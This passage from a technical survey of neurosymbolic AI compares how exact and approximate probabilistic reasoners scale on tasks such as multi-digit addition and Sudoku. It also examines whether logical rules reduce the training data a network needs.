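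Running a circuit takes time proportional to its size, but compiling a formula into a circuit is harder. Because weighted model counting is #P-hard, no known compiler can quickly produce a small circuit for every formula. In the worst case, the circuit grows exponentially with the size of the formula.

This can happen abruptly, as in Sudoku. *KLay* (Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) uses a circuit of only 2,408 nodes for the rules of 4 × 4 Sudoku. A 9 × 9 board has 810 pairs of cells that must differ, and according to *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026), no existing compiler can turn those rules into a usable circuit in reasonable time.

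### Adding longer numbers

The usual scaling test is to add two handwritten numbers of N digits each, with only the sum as a label. There are 2N images with ten possible digits each, so there are 10<sup>2N</sup> possible readings: 100 for one-digit numbers, 10,000 for two digits and 100 million for four. The circuits that Maene and colleagues use for one, two and three digits have 776, 12,660 and 1,015,867 nodes.

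Suppose the label is 63 and the network gives these probabilities:

| Image | More likely digit | Less likely digit |
|---|---|---|
| First number, tens | 2 (0.9) | 3 (0.1) |
| First number, units | 8 (0.8) | 3 (0.2) |
| Second number, tens | 3 (0.6) | 4 (0.4) |
| Second number, units | 5 (0.7) | 0 (0.3) |

Three of the 16 combinations add up to 63: 28 + 35 (probability 0.3024), 23 + 40 (0.0216) and 33 + 30 (0.0036). The probability of the label is the sum of these three probabilities, 0.3276.

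Column addition gives the same result without listing the combinations. The units column must end in 3. It does so with a carry if the digits are 8 and 5 (probability 0.56), and without a carry if they are 3 and 0 (0.06). The tens digits must add up to 5 if there is a carry (0.54) or 6 if there isn't (0.42). The total probability is 0.56 × 0.54 + 0.06 × 0.42 = 0.3276.

The tens column needs only the probability of each possible carry, regardless of which digits produced it. Each column has 2 × 100 = 200 combinations of carry and digits, so adding two 500-digit numbers takes about 100,000 small calculations instead of 10<sup>1000</sup>. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* reports that ordinary exact circuits also handle long additions well if the program includes the carries and the compiler arranges the variables suitably. Addition therefore doesn't require the million-node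 circuit for three digits, which seems to result from how the programmers wrote the problem.

*DeepProofLog* (Jiao, Castellano Ontiveros and colleagues, 2025) gives a general condition for this shortcut. The problem must have a recursive form in which only the next goal is open at each step, with a manageable number of options. Someone has to find that form, and Sudoku has no obvious equivalent of a carry because each cell shares a row, column or box with 20 others.

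### Long proofs and many proofs

A long proof doesn't have to be slow. Adding 500-digit numbers, for example, takes hundreds of steps but can still be fast. The number of alternative proofs, and how they overlap, can affect speed much more than length does.

Suppose the film club wants to know the probability that Alice is connected to Carol. If only a chain of 40 uncertain friendships connects them, there is one proof, and its probability is the product of the 40 friendships' probabilities. *XLOG* (Dubrovin, Pospelov and Sabitov, 2026), a company's description of its own logic engine, reports compiling circuits for chains of 5 to 40 friendships in 1.2 to 11.7 milliseconds.

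Now suppose the club has only seven members, but any two of them may be friends. Each proof needs at most six friendships, but there are 326 routes from Alice to Carol that include nobody twice. With ten members there are 109,601. Many routes share friendships, so adding their probabilities would count some worlds more than once. Valentin and colleagues tested ProbLog, the probabilistic logic language that DeepProbLog is based on, on networks of this kind. ProbLog was faster than their own system on networks of up to five nodes, but timed out on those with seven or more.

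### Running circuits on graphics processors

Older systems evaluate a circuit one node at a time. A graphics processor is fast only when it can do many operations at once, so this wastes most of its capacity. Maene and colleagues measured the effect with a circuit of 1.1 million nodes, on the task of finding a low-weight path across a 12 × 12 map. One upward and one downward pass for 128 examples took 11.5 seconds on an ordinary processor and 18.9 on a graphics processor.

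The KLay software sorts a circuit's nodes into layers by their height above the inputs. If a node uses a value from more than one layer below, KLay adds nodes that pass the value up one layer at a time. Each layer then depends only on the one below it, and the graphics processor can compute it at once by copying the right values and adding or multiplying them in groups. KLay also merges identical parts of different circuits, so the circuits for all 19 possible sums of two digits can share one structure.

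KLay reduced the two passes on the map task to 1.6 milliseconds, less than the 2.8 milliseconds the neural network took. In two-digit addition, going through the training data once took 1.25 seconds, compared with 323 seconds in DeepProbLog. KLay still computes exact probabilities. But it starts from a finished circuit, so it doesn't help with finding explanations or compiling them. In Jiao and colleagues' comparison, it exceeded the 24-hour limit on four-digit addition.

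XLOG also compiles on the graphics processor and keeps the data there. Dubrovin and colleagues found that moving data between processors would take about 16% of a typical training step. In one-digit addition, the first pass through the data took 71.7 seconds, and later passes, which reused stored circuits, took 0.25 seconds. Compilation is only a small part of that difference. XLOG proves that each new circuit matches its formula before using it, and in the tests on chains this check took about 99% of the compile time. On five small programs, XLOG was 45 to 100 times slower than ProbLog2, a mature system that runs on an ordinary processor.

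### Keeping only some explanations

Scallop reduces computation by keeping only the $k$ most probable proofs. For the sum 63, it would calculate 0.3024 with $k=1$ and 0.324 with $k=2$, both close to the exact 0.3276 because the network already assigns most of the probability to a few digits. At the start of training, every digit has a probability of 0.1, so the 64 pairs of numbers that add up to 63 are equally likely. With the commonly used $k=3$, Scallop discards 61 of them. The user chooses $k$, but the resulting error depends on the probability of the discarded proofs, which nobody has calculated.

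The effect of keeping only a few proofs on learning varies by task. Valentin and colleagues trained several systems to identify 11 plant species from the margin, shape and texture of a leaf, which allow only 120 combinations. Scallop reached 77.1% with a few proofs and 76.9% with all of them, and using fewer cut the time from 56 minutes to under six. On two-digit addition, Scallop with $k=3$ averaged 82.6%, with a standard deviation of 21 points between runs, while exact methods reached 91%. Keeping fewer proofs does not always save time either. Maene and colleagues found that Scallop took 601 seconds for one pass through the two-digit data, almost twice as long as DeepProbLog, which is exact.

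Other systems draw random symbols from the network's probabilities, run the symbolic program on them and learn from the results, so the program can be any ordinary code. On the leaf task, ISED and REINFORCE, which both work this way, reached about 80%, but a third such method, NASR, did no better than chance. When the task is to add two numbers, fewer samples fit the label as the numbers get longer. With two-digit numbers, an untrained network produces a sum of 63 in 0.64% of samples, but with N-digit numbers the share for any sum is at most 10<sup>−N</sup>. Seibt and colleagues found that their method tolerates moderate errors in the estimated probabilities, but that with more noise the results vary more between runs and training may eventually break down.

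A-NeSI replaces slow exact reasoning with additional neural networks that learn to predict its conclusions. It trains these networks on examples simulated from the rules. Each estimate then takes only 0.014 to 0.035 seconds per example, even for eight-digit numbers. However, the method requires extra training and gives no bound on the error.

### Searching without a circuit

DPNL computes the probability of the labelled answer without building a circuit or a list of explanations. It starts with no digits fixed and calls an oracle, a program that checks whether the digits fixed so far make the answer certain, impossible or still open. DPNL returns 1 if the answer is certain and 0 if it is impossible. If the answer is still open, DPNL picks an image whose digit is not yet fixed, repeats the procedure with each possible digit for that image, and adds up the results, weighted by the network's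 probabilities.

For the sum 63, with an oracle that checks the units column first, the search runs as follows:

1. With nothing fixed, the answer is open. DPNL splits on the first number's units digit (8 or 3) and then on the second number's (5 or 0).
2. The pairs 8, 0 and 3, 5 both add up to 8, so the sum can't end in 3. The oracle rules them out, and DPNL never looks at their tens digits.
3. The pair 8, 5 leaves the answer open. DPNL splits on the tens digits, and only 2 and 3 work, which gives this branch a value of 0.54.
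4. The pair 3, 0 is also open. Here 2 and 4 or 3 and 3 work, for a value of 0.42.
5. Weighting the two branches gives 0.56 × 0.54 + 0.06 × 0.42 = 0.3276.

With all ten digits possible, 90 of the 100 pairs of units digits fail immediately, which removes 9,000 of the 10,000 combinations. But ten pairs remain in every column, so each extra digit still multiplies the work by about ten. The published algorithm also repeats work, because it searches the tens column separately for 8 + 5 and 9 + 4 even though both carry 1. Storing results by carry would avoid this repetition, but the search would then amount to column addition.

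The result is exact whether the oracle is the addition program itself or a logic solver. The addition program runs until it needs a digit that DPNL hasn't fixed yet. A logic solver can rule out more combinations at once, but each call takes longer.

ApproxDPNL runs the same search but can stop early, because it keeps a lower and an upper bound on the probability, starting at 0 and 1. Ruling out the two pairs in step 2 lowers the upper bound to 1 − 0.24 − 0.14 = 0.62. After step 3, the bounds are 0.302 and 0.362. The gap of 0.06 is the probability of the one branch it hasn't searched. If it stops there and takes the midpoint, the error can't exceed 0.03.

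In a test with random digit probabilities instead of a trained network, DPNL solved additions of seven or more digits, on which ProbLog timed out. Training is more demanding because it needs such a calculation for every example. The table gives the percentage of correct sums after training and the reasoning time per training example in seconds:

| System | 2 digits | 3 digits | 4 digits | 8 digits |
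|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPNL, exact | 91.0 / 0.030 | 87.4 / 0.48 | 83.2 / 6.1 | timed out |
| ApproxDPNL, error limit | 90.6 / 0.006 | 87.3 / 0.043 | 82.2 / 0.67 | timed out |
| ApproxDPNL, time limit | 91.2 / 0.006 | 86.4 / 0.027 | 82.7 / 0.27 | 72.3 / 1.9 |
| DeepProbLog | 91.0 / 0.48 | timed out | timed out | timed out |
| DeepProbLog, best proofs first | 89.5 / 0.026 | 83.7 / 0.12 | timed out | timed out |
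| Scallop, all proofs | timed out | timed out | timed out | timed out |
| Scallop, three proofs | 82.6 / 0.024 | 75.2 / 0.95 | timed out | timed out |
| A-NeSI, "explain" version | 89.5 / 0.021 | 77.1 / 0.022 | 65.8 / 0.027 | 70.2 / 0.035 |

Exact DPNL becomes 16 times slower from two digits to three and 13 times slower from three to four, roughly as expected. If this continued, a single eight-digit example would take about two days.

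The comparison puts A-NeSI at a disadvantage because, in the tests of up to four digits, every system saw the training data only once. Its developers reported 92.6% accuracy on four digits after 100 passes. At eight digits, where all the systems trained for longer, A-NeSI was more than 50 times as fast as ApproxDPNL and almost as accurate. Its results also varied less between runs, with a standard deviation of 3 points, compared with 26 for ApproxDPNL.

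Stopping the reasoner early works only if the time limit is not too short. On the task of deciding whether a 4 × 4 grid of handwritten digits is a valid Sudoku, ApproxDPNL got 53% right with a limit of 0.06 seconds per example, barely better than guessing. Its accuracy rose to 82% with 0.07 seconds and 88% with 0.08 seconds, and longer limits added little. On 9 × 9 grids, exact DPNL timed out, while ApproxDPNL reached 75.7% and A-NeSI reached 72.3% with the same pretrained digit classifier.

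### Letting a network choose the proof steps

DeepProofLog avoids counting possible worlds by assigning probabilities to the steps of a proof instead. At each point in the proof, a neural network uses the whole current goal to assign probabilities to the available next steps. The system multiplies the probabilities of a proof's steps to get the probability of that proof, then adds up the probabilities of the successful proofs.

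Suppose the goal is to show that Bob likes Star Trek. The network might assign a probability of 0.6 to trying the friendship rule, 0.3 to trying the similarity rule and 0.1 to giving up. If the search then succeeds 50% of the time after the friendship rule and 90% of the time after the similarity rule, its overall chance of success is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.57. The two proofs may share facts, but each search follows only one of them, so adding their probabilities doesn't count anything twice. The drawback is that 0.57 is the chance that this search finds a proof, not the probability that Bob likes the film.

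In addition, the two meanings coincide, because each choice of digits corresponds to exactly one proof. Jiao and colleagues used the carry method to compute exact probabilities, and also tested a version that learns from sampled proofs. Their table gives the percentage of correct sums and the training time in minutes, with a limit of 24 hours:

| System | 4 digits | 15 digits | 100 digits | 200 digits | 500 digits |
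|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProofLog, exact | 94.0 / 25 | 80.8 / 42 | 37.8 / 106 | 23.2 / 128 | 6.0 / 469 |
| DeepProofLog, sampled | 93.5 / 26 | 76.9 / 50 | 0 / 283 | 0 / 296 | 0 / 865 |
| DeepSoftLog, exact | 93.5 / 880 | 77.1 / 1,325 | timed out | timed out | timed out |
| DeepStochLog, exact | 92.7 / 141 | timed out | timed out | timed out | timed out |
| KLay, exact | timed out | timed out | timed out | timed out | timed out |
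| EXAL, sampled | 91.8 / 32 | 73.3 / 145 | timed out | timed out | timed out |
| A-NeSI, learned | 92.6 / 70 | 75.9 / 917 | timed out | timed out | timed out |
| Scallop, three proofs | 92.3 / 74 | timed out | timed out | timed out | timed out |

For most of the competing systems, the accuracies are the best published ones and only the times come from new runs. Scallop completes four digits here but not in the test by Valentin and colleagues, so whether a system times out depends partly on the hardware, the settings and the program. DeepSoftLog, a relative of DeepProbLog, also uses carries but took more than 30 times as long as DeepProofLog on 15 digits, so a good encoding apparently also needs an efficient implementation.

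Small errors in reading digits can explain the low scores on long numbers, so these scores don't indicate bad reasoning. A sum of two 100-digit numbers is correct only if the network reads all 200 digits correctly, so a score of 37.8% corresponds to about 99.5% accuracy per digit. The longest tests also contain very few sums. Each image is used only once, so the 10,000 test images make ten pairs of 500-digit numbers, and a score of 6% means less than one correct sum per run on average.

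The sampled version fails completely at 100 digits, even though it samples only digits that can still lead to the labelled sum. Every sample therefore fits the label, but far too many combinations fit for it to find the right one.

DeepProofLog also handles databases. It learns which proof steps to take by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for proving a true statement and −1 for proving a false one. On a database of 19,845 family relations, a method that instantiates rules selectively created 18,071 ground versions for proofs of depth 1 and 181,095 for depth 3, while DeepProofLog needed 12,334 evaluations. On WordNet, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.834, compared with 0.833 for the ordinary network whose scores it started from. DeepProofLog made proofs computationally feasible at that size, but they barely improved the predictions.

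### Approximations that lose the connection

The fastest approximation treats the parts of a formula as independent and multiplies their probabilities, as product fuzzy logic does. For the sum 63, the units column fits with probability 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. The tens column fits with probability 0.54 with a carry and 0.42 without one, for a total of 0.96. The product is 0.60, nearly twice the correct 0.3276, because it includes cases where the units column produces a carry but the tens column doesn't include it.

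*Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* tested whether such errors harm learning. They didn't on visual Sudoku or on checking whether all the objects in a scene differ, where even the crude method identified close to 99% of the symbols correctly. It did much worse on long additions, multiplication and counting distinct objects. The paper suggests that the cause is auxiliary symbols, such as carries and running counts, that different parts of the calculation have to agree on.

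Its own method, APRICOT, stores each rule as a chain of small matrices, multiplies the chains and compresses the product. It estimated probabilities orders of magnitude more accurately than the independence shortcut did, and handled problems too large for the exact compiler it was compared with. But some compressed versions of the 9 × 9 Sudoku rules could not reliably tell valid boards from invalid ones, even though they gave almost the right number of valid boards.

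### When the reasoner is needed only once

After training with direct supervision, the network usually answers alone, which avoids the reasoner's computation. The semantic loss needs a circuit during training, but a fixed rule such as "exactly one film" needs only one circuit for the whole dataset, whereas two-digit addition has 199 possible sums, each with its own explanation set. Dickens and colleagues point out that training with rules can also avoid computationally intensive corrections to the network's predictions afterwards.

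Designers can also leave the reasoner out of training and use it only afterwards. *Casper* tests this on sums of handwritten digits. Applying its projection layer only when the system answered gave most of the improvement in the sums, and training with the layer barely changed how well the network read the digits.

### Can these systems scale?

Marra and colleagues list the claim that "Probabilistic circuits and NeSy cannot scale" among the field's misconceptions, replying that scalability depends on the representation, the structure of the problem, the type of question and the accuracy required. They accept that exact reasoning can remain intractable, but argue that this doesn't rule out the whole approach. Some of them, including Marra, Genevès and Schiex, helped develop methods that the paper cites.

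Results on addition support the reply. DeepProbLog couldn't finish training on three-digit numbers in the test by Valentin and colleagues, while DeepProofLog trained on 500-digit numbers in under eight hours without approximating. But addition is an unusually favourable case, because a single carry summarises everything that earlier columns contribute. These results are therefore weak evidence about problems with many overlapping constraints, such as 9 × 9 Sudoku, where the exact methods still fail.

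Protein design is a better example of scale. A protein is a chain of amino acids, each of which can interact with many others. Marra and colleagues describe a training method that replaces one calculation over the whole protein with a separate calculation for each position, given the amino acids at the other positions. This method can train on proteins with several thousand interacting amino acids. After training, a discrete solver produces the design.

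That success depends on an approximation, which is often good enough for training because training only requires the direction in which to adjust the network's weights. Marra and colleagues acknowledge that certifying an answer may take far more computation than training does, so a system fast enough to train may still be too slow to certify its answers.

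## Does either design need less training data?

Rules can reduce the need for training data by excluding answers that a network would otherwise need examples to reject. For example, the car must stop or go depending on three symbols: green light, red light and pedestrian. The symbols have eight combinations, so there are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 ways to assign "stop" or "go" to them. The rule "stop for pedestrians" fixes the answer for four combinations, which leaves 16 possible assignments. Adding "stop at red lights" fixes two more combinations and reduces the possible assignments to four.

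A textbook result from learning theory converts candidates into examples. Suppose one candidate is correct and the learner picks any candidate that fits all its examples. To keep the error rate below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

$$n\ge\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

random examples, where $|H|$ is the number of candidates. For an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence, that means 86 examples for 256 candidates, 58 for 16 and 44 for four. The two rules eliminate 98% of the candidates but only halve the number of examples, because the formula depends on the logarithm.

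The argument fails if a rule is wrong, because the rule then eliminates the correct candidate, and no amount of data can restore it while the system enforces the rule. A rule also doesn't reduce the amount of data needed if the system already learns it from the examples, or if too many labellings satisfy it. For example, a network can satisfy Marra and colleagues' rule that two digits add up to a third by labelling every image 0.

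Even a true and relevant rule can fail to help. In *NeurASP*, Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023) trained a network to find shortest paths through a small grid from which some edges had been removed. Without rules, 22.4% of its answers were correct. Training with the rule that the edges must form a simple path raised this to 28.9%, and further rules that the path must be connected and as short as possible raised it to 40.1%. Adding the rule that a path can't use removed edges lowered it to 22.7%. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to the removed edges differing from grid to grid, which makes this rule hard to generalise.

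### Starting from imperfect rules

Towell and Shavlik compared KBANN with an ordinary network with one hidden layer on two datasets. One was the 106 promoter examples. The other had 3,190 examples of possible splice junctions, the points where a cell removes superfluous DNA while making a protein. They set aside about a quarter of each dataset for testing and trained both networks on growing portions of the rest.

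KBANN needed fewer examples on both tasks, and its advantage shrank as the training set grew. In a separate test with 1,000 splice-junction examples, it was only slightly better than the ordinary network. Towell and Shavlik attribute this to the task's sparse rules, but the larger amount of data could also explain it.

Even inaccurate rules gave KBANN a useful starting structure, which training could then correct. The promoter rules recognise no promoters and are right half the time, no better than guessing. The splice-junction rules are right 61% of the time, largely because they tend to classify sequences as "neither", which is correct for half the examples.

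### A few labels and many images

Xu and colleagues tested the semantic loss on three standard image sets: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The only rule was that each image belongs to exactly one class. The table gives the percentage of test images that the network classified correctly:

| Images | Labels | Without the rule | With the rule |
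|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 100 | 78.46 | 98.38 |
| Digits | 1,000 | 94.26 | 98.78 |
| Digits | all | 99.34 | 99.36 |
| Clothing | 100 | 69.45 | 86.74 |
| Clothing | 1,000 | 80.94 | 89.67 |
| Clothing | all | 89.87 | 89.81 |
| Photographs | 4,000 | 77.13 | 81.79 |
| Photographs | all | 90.96 | 90.92 |

With 100 labels the gains were large, but the network with the rule also trained on the remaining images without their labels. For the digits, these were about 49,900 images that the network without the rule never used. With all the labels, the rule made no real difference, because a network that fits its labels already assigns each image one class.

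Xu and colleagues also tried a penalty that uses no logic and only discourages uncertain predictions. It is the entropy of the network's prediction, which for two classes is 0.69 if the probabilities are 0.5 each and 0.33 if they are 0.9 and 0.1. With 100 labelled digits, a network trained with this penalty reached 96.27% accuracy, which accounts for 17.8 of the 19.9 points gained. Most of the improvement seems to come from making confident predictions about unlabelled images, and only about two points from the logical form of the rule.

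### Where Concordia's 20% comes from

Feldstein and colleagues report in their survey that Concordia reduces the need for data by up to 20%. The figure matches their original experiments on film ratings, in which two general recommendation networks did better with rules and 80% of the data than without rules and all of it. With rules and 50% of the data, they also beat the versions without rules trained on 80%, a saving of more than a third. The specialised recommendation network GraphRec was an exception.

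The experiments on recognising group activities in video, which used two image networks, look different. These are average accuracies in percent:

| Network | Half the data | 80% of the data | All the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 68.7 | 77.1 | 90.1 |
| MobileNet with rules | 70.0 | 78.3 | 90.7 |
| Inception-v3 | 71.1 | 84.6 | 89.7 |
| Inception-v3 with rules | 75.2 | 88.6 | 92.8 |

The rules help at every training-set size, but they always add less than the missing data would. When MobileNet has 80% of the data, the rules add 1.2 points, while the remaining 20% would add 13. For Inception-v3 the two gains are closer, at 4.0 and 5.2 points.

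A third task was to link names in biomedical text to the things they refer to. Concordia reached 75.8% without any labels, while its network, trained alone on labelled data, reached 58.5%. However, the rules alone scored 74.7%, so good rules replaced the labels here but showed little sign of helping the network learn.

### Twenty-five boards against 216,000

Kong and colleagues write that NeurASP satisfies every Sudoku constraint after training on 25 examples, while a recurrent relational network needs 216,000 to do comparably well. Yang and colleagues had made a similar comparison in the original NeurASP paper.

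NeurASP's network only has to read the board, because a solver fills it in. Its training examples are computer-generated images of boards, with a label for each of the 81 cells, so 25 boards provide 2,025 labels. The solver can also correct misreadings: if the network can't tell whether a digit is a 1 or a 2, and there is already a 1 in that row, the solver chooses the 2. Yang and colleagues report how many boards the system read without a single mistake:

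| Training boards | Network alone | With the solver |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15% | 71% |
| 19 | 72% | 95% |
| 21 | 85% | 98% |
| 23 | 93% | 100% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% |

With 25 training boards, the network reads everything correctly by itself, so the rules no longer improve the reading. The rules do help with smaller training sets. Reading 95% of boards correctly took 19 training boards with the solver, about a fifth fewer than the between 23 and 25 needed without it.

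The other system had a different task, solving Sudoku puzzles. In *Recurrent Relational Networks*, Palm, Paquet and Winther (2017) trained this network on solved examples. Each cell repeatedly sends messages to the other cells in its row, column and box, and the network learns what the messages should contain. It solved 96.6% of the hardest test puzzles, which had only 17 clues.

The 216,000 puzzles include those for validation and testing. Palm and colleagues' description of the dataset implies that 180,000 were for training, which they made from 38,151 original puzzles by filling in extra cells and swapping digits. They chose that size, so it doesn't show the fewest examples the network needs.

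The recurrent relational network was given digits, not images, and its connections already showed which cells constrain each other, although Kong and colleagues also say that it had to learn both the visual representation and the rules. *Learning to Solve Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Recurrent Transformer* (2023) tests the harder task they describe, using images of digits and no labels for the clues. It reports that the recurrent relational network solved none of the puzzles in either of two datasets. A transformer that applies its layers repeatedly solved 93.5% and 75.6%, also without being given the rules.

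Kong and colleagues anticipate the objection that the two systems learn different things. They reply that this difference is the "mechanism of action", because stating the rules turns a reasoning problem into a perception problem, which needs far fewer examples. This is a good argument if an engineer knows the rules and has a solver. The same network can also handle Sudoku variants with extra rules, such as no repeated digits on the diagonals, without more training. A variant with coloured boards needed retraining on 70 boards.

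But the ratio between the two numbers doesn't measure how efficiently either system learns. If NeurASP's solver received digits, as the recurrent relational network did, it would need no training examples, and the ratio would be infinite. The comparison also doesn't favour composite systems over monolithic ones, because the recurrent relational network has no compiled rules and so isn't a monolithic system.

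### Fewer examples or cheaper labels

In another, less-discussed Sudoku experiment, Yang and colleagues gave a network 63,000 puzzles as digits and trained it to produce the solutions itself. The network solved 29.1% of the test boards after ordinary training and 66.5% after training with the rules, although the rules were used only during training.

This required far more than 25 boards, but *Injecting Logical Constraints into Neural Networks via Straight-Through Estimators* (2023) points out that training with the rules didn't use their solutions. A proper Sudoku has only one solution, which the clues and rules determine, so the solutions add no information. The gap between 29.1% and 66.5% therefore probably comes from how training used the information.

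Digit addition involves a similar trade-off. NeurASP trained on 30,000 pairs of images, or 60,000 images, which is no fewer than the full set of labelled training digits. It needed 30,000 sums as labels instead of 60,000 digits, which saves work if people can supply sums more easily than digits, for example because receipts already list the totals.

Labels that are easy to collect can also be much less informative. *Neural Decision-Propagation for Answer Set Programming* (2026) includes a task in which five images of digits share a single yes-or-no label for whether a particular digit appears among them. Five digits have 100,000 possible readings, of which a "yes" leaves 40,951 and a "no" leaves 59,049. The sum of two digits leaves at most ten of their 100 possible readings.

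A few direct labels can help more than many indirect ones, as Andolfi and Giunchiglia showed using one labelled example per symbol.

### What theory can promise

According to the survey by Feldstein and colleagues, none of the composite frameworks comes with a theory of how background knowledge affects the number of training examples needed. In 2026, Marra and colleagues still presented a reduction in that number as a hypothesis. The available theory mostly covers the related question of how well a network trained through a reasoner will do on new examples.

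The survey cites a 2024 analysis by Wang and colleagues, which derives error bounds for networks trained by weighted model counting. The bounds are of a type named after the mathematician Hans Rademacher. In their general form, for errors between 0 and 1, they state that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{error on new examples}\le\text{training error}+2R_n+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

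Here $n$ is the number of examples, and $R_n$ measures how well the system could fit random noise. A system that can fit anything has a large $R_n$, so a low training error is weak evidence that it will do well on new examples. Correct rules can lower $R_n$ by making some patterns impossible. The last term depends only on the amount of data and the confidence required. At 95% confidence, it is 0.039 for 1,000 examples and 0.012 for 10,000.

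If the training labels are sums, a bound of this form limits the errors in sums. It limits the errors in digits only if the sums determine the digits. If the network assigns the same label to all images of the same digit, one can work out when the sums determine the digits.

Suppose the training data contain only the pairs 1 + 2 = 3 and 2 + 3 = 5. A network could read 1 as 2, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4, and both sums would still be right. In general, if it reads 1 too high by some amount, it must read 2 too low and 3 too high by the same amount to get both sums right. If the data also contain 1 + 3 = 4, the network must read all three digits correctly to get every sum right, because equal errors in 1 and 3 would make their sum wrong.

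Any loop with an odd number of pairs fixes all the digits linked to it in this way. The shortest such loop is a pair of equal digits, such as 5 + 5. Without an odd loop, the readings can shift unless that would take a digit below 0 or above 9. The network would therefore learn less about the digits from a million copies of the first two pairs than from one copy of the third. No such simple test exists for rules in general, since deciding whether a task has reasoning shortcuts is coNP-complete.

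### An experiment that would compare the designs

None of these studies keeps the task and the rules fixed while changing only the design. Most compare a system that has rules with one that doesn't. Concordia's developers considered a wider comparison but found that TensorLog didn't support the rules their tasks needed. DeepProbLog couldn't update its facts or learn across video frames, and it would have been too slow for the recommendation data.

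Both designs need the same amount of training data if a circuit inside a network and a separate reasoner compute the same exact probability from the same rules. They then produce the same gradients, so each example changes the network's weights in the same way. Their data needs can differ only if the designs calculate with uncertainty differently, apply the rules at different stages, or let training change different things.

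An experiment could test these possibilities on DNA sequences, using a known set of rules to generate the labels so that the researchers control which rules are correct. It would compare five systems:

- a KBANN network, which can revise its rules
- a network with the rules in a fixed circuit
- DeepProbLog with the same rules
- a network trained with the semantic loss
- a network without rules

The researchers would train each system on 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 examples, drawing several random samples of each size and putting the same effort into tuning each system. They would record how many examples each system needs to reach a given accuracy, and count any labels for intermediate concepts separately. The fixed circuit and DeepProbLog should give matching results, so a mismatch would suggest a problem with the set-up.

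They would then repeat the experiment with some of the rules deliberately damaged. The systems that keep the rules fixed should need the fewest examples when the rules are correct. With damaged rules, KBANN should overtake those systems once it has enough data to correct the errors, and the experiment would show how much data that takes.

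## How well does the division fit today's systems, including language models with solvers?

A DeepProbLog program and a network with a built-in circuit can compute the same probabilities and gradients from the same rules. Under the survey's definitions, however, the network is monolithic and DeepProbLog is composite. Several other systems are just as hard to classify.

### Systems that fit both descriptions

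DeepProbLog counts as composite because its rules are in a separate logic program. But software such as KLay can run DeepProbLog's compiled circuits on a graphics processor as layers of additions and multiplications. Judged by this stage alone, the system would count as monolithic, because every step from the image to the answer is a tensor operation and the survey classes reasoning by tensor operations as monolithic.

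Logic Tensor Networks have the opposite problem. The survey calls them monolithic because they turn formulas into tensor operations, but these operations often only compute a training loss. If an engineer trains a film recommender with the rule "every science fiction fan likes Star Trek", the trained system predicts whether Bob likes Star Trek by running the "likes" network on his features, without evaluating the rule. The survey classifies the semantic loss as composite, although a network trained with it makes predictions the same way.

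Three plain questions sort such cases better:

- Where are the rules?
- What runs when the system answers?
- Can someone replace the reasoner without retraining the network?

| System | Where the rules are | What runs | Replaceable reasoner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBANN | In weights that training changes | The network | No |
| TensorLog | In a program, compiled into matrix products | The matrix products | Yes, by recompiling |
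| Logic Tensor Networks, as a penalty | In the training loss | The network | No reasoner left |
| Semantic loss | In the training loss | The network | No reasoner left |
| Network with a circuit layer | In a fixed circuit | The network and the circuit | Yes, with a new circuit |
| DeepProbLog | In a logic program, compiled into circuits | The network and a circuit | Yes, with a new program |

Logic Tensor Networks and the semantic loss get the same answers on every question, although the survey puts them on opposite sides of the division. The circuit layer and DeepProbLog differ only in how people write and store the rules.

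The answers also show whether people can edit the rules, and whether the rules can guarantee or explain the system's output. Kong and colleagues similarly classify systems by whether the training data, the network's architecture, or an explicit solver or checker makes the output obey the constraints.

### One back end for many languages

New software blurs the boundary between the two designs. *DeepLog* (Manhaeve, Colamonaco and colleagues, 2026) implements the abstract DeepLog machine in PyTorch, a standard library for building neural networks. The user writes rules in a logical language and chooses a semantics. DeepLog then compiles the rules into an arithmetic circuit and packages it as an ordinary PyTorch module. Labels on the module's inputs and outputs record what each number means, so the software can connect modules automatically and detect mismatches.

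One of the paper's examples is a classifier with three classes, two of which imply the third. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and animal, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.7. DeepLog can compile the two rules, that cats are animals and that dogs are animals, using either probabilistic logic or product fuzzy logic. In probabilistic logic, both rules hold if the image shows an animal or if it shows none of the three, so the circuit computes their probability as 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.796. The negative logarithm of this, 0.23, is the semantic loss. In product fuzzy logic, the rule for cats holds to degree 0.82 and the rule for dogs to degree 0.94, so together they hold to degree 0.77.

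Manhaeve and colleagues also show how to rebuild Logic Tensor Networks from parts. The developer supplies the fuzzy connectives, a function for "there exists", and predicates such as equality, defined as $e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert}$. The same back end can run DeepProbLog-style programs much faster than DeepProbLog itself. In their view, nearly all neuro-symbolic systems follow the same procedure of listing symbolic structures, attaching neural scores to them and combining the scores.

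If one back end can run both Logic Tensor Networks and DeepProbLog, the operations a computer performs can't be what makes the first monolithic and the second composite. But the claim that DeepLog can rebuild any neuro-symbolic system is probably too strong, because a trained KBANN network may no longer match any formula that someone could compile.

Goessmann, Schütte and colleagues (2026), in *A tensor network formalism for neuro-symbolic AI*, reach a similar point through mathematics. They represent facts, rules and probability distributions as tensors, which here are tables with one number for each combination of values of some variables. Their basic operation is contraction:

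$$\langle\tau\rangle(x_{\text{open}})=\sum_{x_{\text{other}}}\;\prod_e \tau^e(x_e)$$

It multiplies the matching entries of all the tables $\tau^e$, then sums the products over every variable except the "open" ones, whose values the user wants to know.

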